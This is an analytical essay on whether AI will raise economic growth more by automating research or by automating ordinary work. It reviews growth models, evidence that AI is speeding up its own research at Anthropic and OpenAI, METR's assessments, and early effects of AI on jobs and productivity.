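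The 4% also comes from a January 2026 draft, with a warning that its numbers would change. The March version, Jones and Tonetti (2026), leaves it out. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy grow like the computer industry. In this model, weak links therefore delay the explosion by decades but don't necessarily prevent it.

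The historical pattern is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task on a long list, a measurement they call "heroic". They calculate from its answers that 87% of US TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. That result fits Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on automation. It isn't evidence against the importance of research, however, because developing the machines took research.

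In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts the model but rejects its timing. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented. One blogger's forecast about robots is weak evidence, but the post identifies the main point of disagreement, which is how soon machines will take over the scarcest tasks. Once people no longer do those tasks, the difficulty of replacing people no longer limits growth. Jones also argues, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

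If weak links strongly limit output, it is hard to say whether research or broad automation matters more for growth. Research raises output mainly by enabling machines to do more ordinary work, so a world with brilliant AI researchers would still grow fairly slowly if humans remained its cooks, nurses and electricians. But without research, machines would never become good enough to take over those jobs.

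Epoch AI's GATE model makes the pace of automation depend on investment rather than on a historical trend. Companies spend money on chips and software research, the extra computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more investment. Growth can become much faster as a result, and it can depart suddenly from past trends. But GATE's results depend on an assumption about how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of work, and nobody has a good way to measure that in advance.

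### How much AI could speed up research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones asks the narrower question of how much faster a research field would progress on the same budget. His answer depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. He counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines, as well as AI.

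In the main example, machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those tasks and the other machines stayed the same, it would be just 1.44 times as fast. The gains become dramatic only when machines also take over work from people:

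| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress if machines become 10 times as productive | Speed if they become infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |
| 100% | 22.5 times | no limit |

A data center full of geniuses could therefore speed up progress less than tenfold if people still had to do half of their current research tasks. Raising the share of tasks that machines do from 50% to 90% helps more than raising their productivity on those tasks from ten times a person's to infinity. Benjamin Jones expects the results to differ by field, because software and pure mathematics consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments.

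The elasticity of 0.5 comes partly from a study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study measured how research output varied with the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is a good argument that some research tasks are bottlenecks, but it applies less to an AI system that could also choose the question and interpret the answer.

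Faster research also runs into diminishing returns. If β for the whole economy is 3.1, making all research 2.25 times as productive would eventually make technology about 30% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Making research ten times as productive would make technology roughly twice as advanced. These large gains would not produce explosive growth unless the extra output also paid for more AI researchers.

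### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) looks for a feedback loop in current data. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Gaining one point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. Assuming efficiency rises in proportion to research, AI progress can accelerate without extra people or chips only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

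Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from seeing no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would require a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

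They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but that the loop is getting stronger. The first conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that doubling research eventually doubles software efficiency, an r of 1. At the r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the engineers' reported gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the gain from the latest improvements could be larger.

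Even a loop that passes the threshold might not keep going. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then progress would stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts and expect them because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

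An acceleration in AI research might also do little for the economy. The loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, such as finding faster algorithms, while economic growth depends on "broad" ones. AI companies can check automatically whether an algorithm runs faster, but not whether an AI system has run a hotel well. A software-only singularity could therefore produce major advances in mathematics and programming while most industries change slowly. Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of the economic value comes from even if they are wrong about the singularity.

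The loop could still draw on money earned outside research. If better AI brings a company more revenue, the company can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. This can happen while AI's effect on national output is too small to notice.

### Why the date of infinity means little

Most of these models treat growth as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because each system has to exist before it can help build the next. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that accounting for these steps changes the result.

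Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the previous one's ability. The abilities of successive generations are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If a generation takes six months, ability reaches 1,806 after two years. In the equivalent continuous equation, ability becomes infinite after six months.

With steps of fixed length, ability can grow extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite by a particular date. It can do so only if the steps keep getting shorter quickly enough. If the first step took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many steps would fit into four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that companies could shorten the steps without limit. Training takes time, and so does building a new generation of chips.

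Ord also doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to become literally infinite. A singularity in six years is better read as very fast growth that some other limit would eventually stop. The delays matter especially for chip research, which has the largest weight in the explosion condition. That condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but each cycle of a feedback loop that depends on new chip factories could take years.

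Forecasters have estimated the probability of parts of this process, as Davidson did for software progress, but these estimates are judgments, not measurements. In a survey that the research organization METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but this could happen without an explosion following.

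## Evidence from AI in use: research tasks and ordinary work

How fast automated research raises growth depends heavily on which tasks AI takes over first. In early 2025 Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it could fully take over research. By late 2026 AI had done neither, but it had made enough progress on both that parts of the prediction could be tested.

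### What a list of job tasks can show

Erdil and Barnett based the prediction partly on how they labelled the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a US survey that covers about 1,000 occupations. They thought six of the tasks needed only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work. These include writing journal articles and applying for grants. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and following safety procedures with toxic materials, the last of which O*NET ranks as the most important of the 14.

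Six of 14 is 43%. Weighting the tasks by O*NET's importance scores gives 40%, so the result doesn't depend on a few minor tasks. Some of the labels are debatable, though. For example, Erdil and Barnett decided that abstract reasoning is enough for teaching laboratory procedures to physicians but not for planning studies of disease.

They then used the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups, based on whether the tasks need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or someone physically present. They conclude in the Epoch AI article that much of research involves physical work or the ability to complete a long project independently.

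This is good evidence that a system that can only reason could not replace a medical scientist. It is much weaker evidence about which jobs will be automated first, because Erdil and Barnett labeled only research jobs. Nurses, cooks and electricians have to be physically present too. To show that ordinary jobs will be automated first, Erdil and Barnett would have needed to label those jobs in the same way.

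The labels also leave out partial automation. If AI wrote a scientist's papers and grant applications, the scientist would have more time for experiments, and research would speed up long before AI could do the whole job.

AI research needs its own task list because it is "a primarily digital domain", as Chan and colleagues put it. O*NET is little help because its closest occupation has 15 tasks, and the first, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction.

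The ratings are subjective, and a rising average would be hard to interpret. Some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may disappear if AI systems can share results in other ways. But the list can show which parts of the job AI has reached, and OpenAI has since used it for that.

### Reasons to expect AI research to go first

Critics of the Epoch AI article gave several reasons in 2025 why AI companies might automate their own research early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would save money even if the first capable AI systems were expensive to run. The companies understand this work better than any other and have records of how their staff do it. Few regulations require a person to do AI research, whereas some other professions have such requirements.

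Failures are also easier to tolerate in research than in ordinary work. A bakery can test a hundred yeasts and keep only the best one, but it can't sell bread that makes one customer in a hundred sick. An AI system that is often wrong but occasionally produces an excellent result may therefore be useful in research before anyone would trust it with ordinary work.

Chan and colleagues make some of the same points, and add that AI research has many clear measures of success. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* goes further, predicting that for a year or two AI companies will put their best people on skills that help AI research, leaving public models much worse at other work than they could be. Automation would then reach teachers and fiction writers later than researchers, but more abruptly.

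The evidence from pay is less clear than the critics suggest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, at a median of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. So a company that wanted to earn the most from ordinary work would also start with software, and the same skills would speed up its own research.

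The critics also argued that a country that automated research on AI, chips, cyberattacks and weapons might gain a great deal of power without much effect on its GDP. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. This weakens Erdil and Barnett's prediction about the order of automation, since a government that fears a rival has reason to automate research first even if other uses would add more to output. It doesn't contradict their claims about economic value.

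### How much of the research AI now does

AI companies have automated much of their own programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a broader measure from Anthropic, in which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

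OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. The figure had been below one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to over $150,000 in a year of 250 workdays.

Use was also growing faster among OpenAI's researchers than in its other teams. This is some of the most direct evidence against Erdil and Barnett's order, because both groups work for the same company and presumably have much the same tools. But OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

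People still make most of the high-level decisions. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This may understate AI's role in planning, because the measure counts the text that agents produce, and a decision can take far fewer words than a program. Agents also needed help with narrower work. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

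Two tests at Anthropic suggest how far AI has come in research judgment. In one, AI agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

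In the other test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. In April 2026, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. AI seems useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but it is not yet a substitute for their best judgment.

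METR, which also tests AI models, found a similar split. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

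AI has advanced research furthest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the blogger djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than it counted for all of 1992 to 2025. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

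Erdil and Barnett had classed proving theorems as abstract reasoning, which is consistent with these results. The results fit the prediction less well, because AI was resolving long-open problems in one field while most ordinary jobs still needed people. But mathematics is a small field that needs no laboratory, and few of the proofs will add to GDP soon.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

If AI lets a researcher write code eight times as fast, AI as a whole does not improve eight times as fast, because coding is only one part of research. The available estimates shrink as they get closer to measuring overall progress:

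| What became faster | Estimate | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | Spring 2026 against 2024 |
| Output of Anthropic research staff, by their own estimate | 4 times | March 2026, with AI against without |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 against the 19 months before |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Same periods |

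Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The second figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR's own research had also shown that people judge such gains badly.

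The last two figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

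*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. Outsiders can't fully check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The speedup may also be narrower than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found none on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

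Still, a doubling surprised some people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than it was seeing. Redwood Research disagreed, guessing in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff working five times as fast would be enough.

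The two estimates may reflect different views of how much AI research depends on compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the figure Erdil and Barnett used, doubling research output takes about 5.4 times as much research labor if labor and compute have equal weights, and about 31 times as much if compute has a weight of two-thirds. METR's result fits equal weights better, if its estimate is right and staff really are about four times as productive.

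Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the possibility that compute will limit progress later. The doubling is also consistent with Erdil and Barnett's position, because at their elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers could still speed up research by 2.6 to five times. A doubled pace doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating on its own. Chan and colleagues think the gains are approaching the level needed for that but have not reached it.

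### AI in ordinary jobs

AI has also improved quickly at ordinary computer work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

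A rate of 41% means a client would still get worse work than a professional's on more than half of projects, and would have to pay someone to identify them. But the sixteenfold rise in 13 months is as dramatic as any in the research figures. It supports Erdil and Barnett's view that the skills needed for research and for other computer work improve together.

A high score doesn't mean that employers use AI for the work. By early 2026 the best models matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic tasks in many occupations, yet Epoch AI found the economic effects still "muted". One reason is that tests use tidy tasks with clear instructions. An Epoch AI researcher therefore tried AI on three tasks from the job:

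| Task | Result in February 2026 | When the researcher gave AI an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | So many small errors that rewriting it was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | It moved the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

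The last task is the most routine and takes a person about two hours. Programming the website would take several days, yet the researcher expected AI to master that first. In this small sample, technical work came before clerical work, the opposite of what one would expect from Erdil and Barnett. AI companies had trained their models heavily on programming and much less on clicking through websites. Models have improved a lot since February, so the results themselves are probably out of date.

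There are early signs of job losses in occupations that suit chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that the number of call center jobs has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though other causes could have contributed. In the Philippines, however, contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association, as reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). A fall of 5% over almost three years is much smaller than the wave of automation that Erdil and Barnett described.

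The effect on national productivity is smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains came from spending on AI rather than from work done by AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". A gain of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to detect, since annual labor productivity growth often differs from its average by more than that.

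Erdil and Barnett's prediction that most AI revenue will come from outside research is harder to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in spring 2026 that the leading companies' revenue was accelerating, but total revenue doesn't show what customers use AI for. Revenue from coding tools is especially hard to classify because an insurer and a research laboratory can buy the same subscription. The OECD doesn't count writing ordinary business software as research, so much of companies' spending on AI coding tools probably supports Erdil and Barnett's prediction.

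### Which predictions have held up

Erdil and Barnett were right that automating research completely would take much more than reasoning. People at AI companies still choose the problems and intervene in long tasks, and reviewing code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes it faster than people can check it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted much of this in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They expected AI to write most code soon, while engineers moved to planning, testing and coordination. They thought software engineering could be one of the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

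That prediction fits the evidence better than the prediction that ordinary jobs would go first. AI took over a large share of the work in AI research before it did so in most other occupations. The difference seems to come more from adoption than from ability, since AI can now match professionals on many freelance projects that employers still give to people. The critics' points about in-house expertise and light regulation help explain why AI companies could reorganize their own research in months, while other employers have been slower to change.

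Erdil and Barnett also expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing power rather than from AI doing research. More computing power may still account for much of the underlying progress, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, Erdil and Barnett already appear to have underestimated how much automated research would contribute.

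Their prediction about full automation is still unresolved. AI could still become able to do most office jobs before it can run a research project without human direction, and laboratory science may need capable robots as much as nursing or cooking does. No one can yet say whether AI will add more to economic output through research or through ordinary work, because the measured gains from both are still too small to compare.
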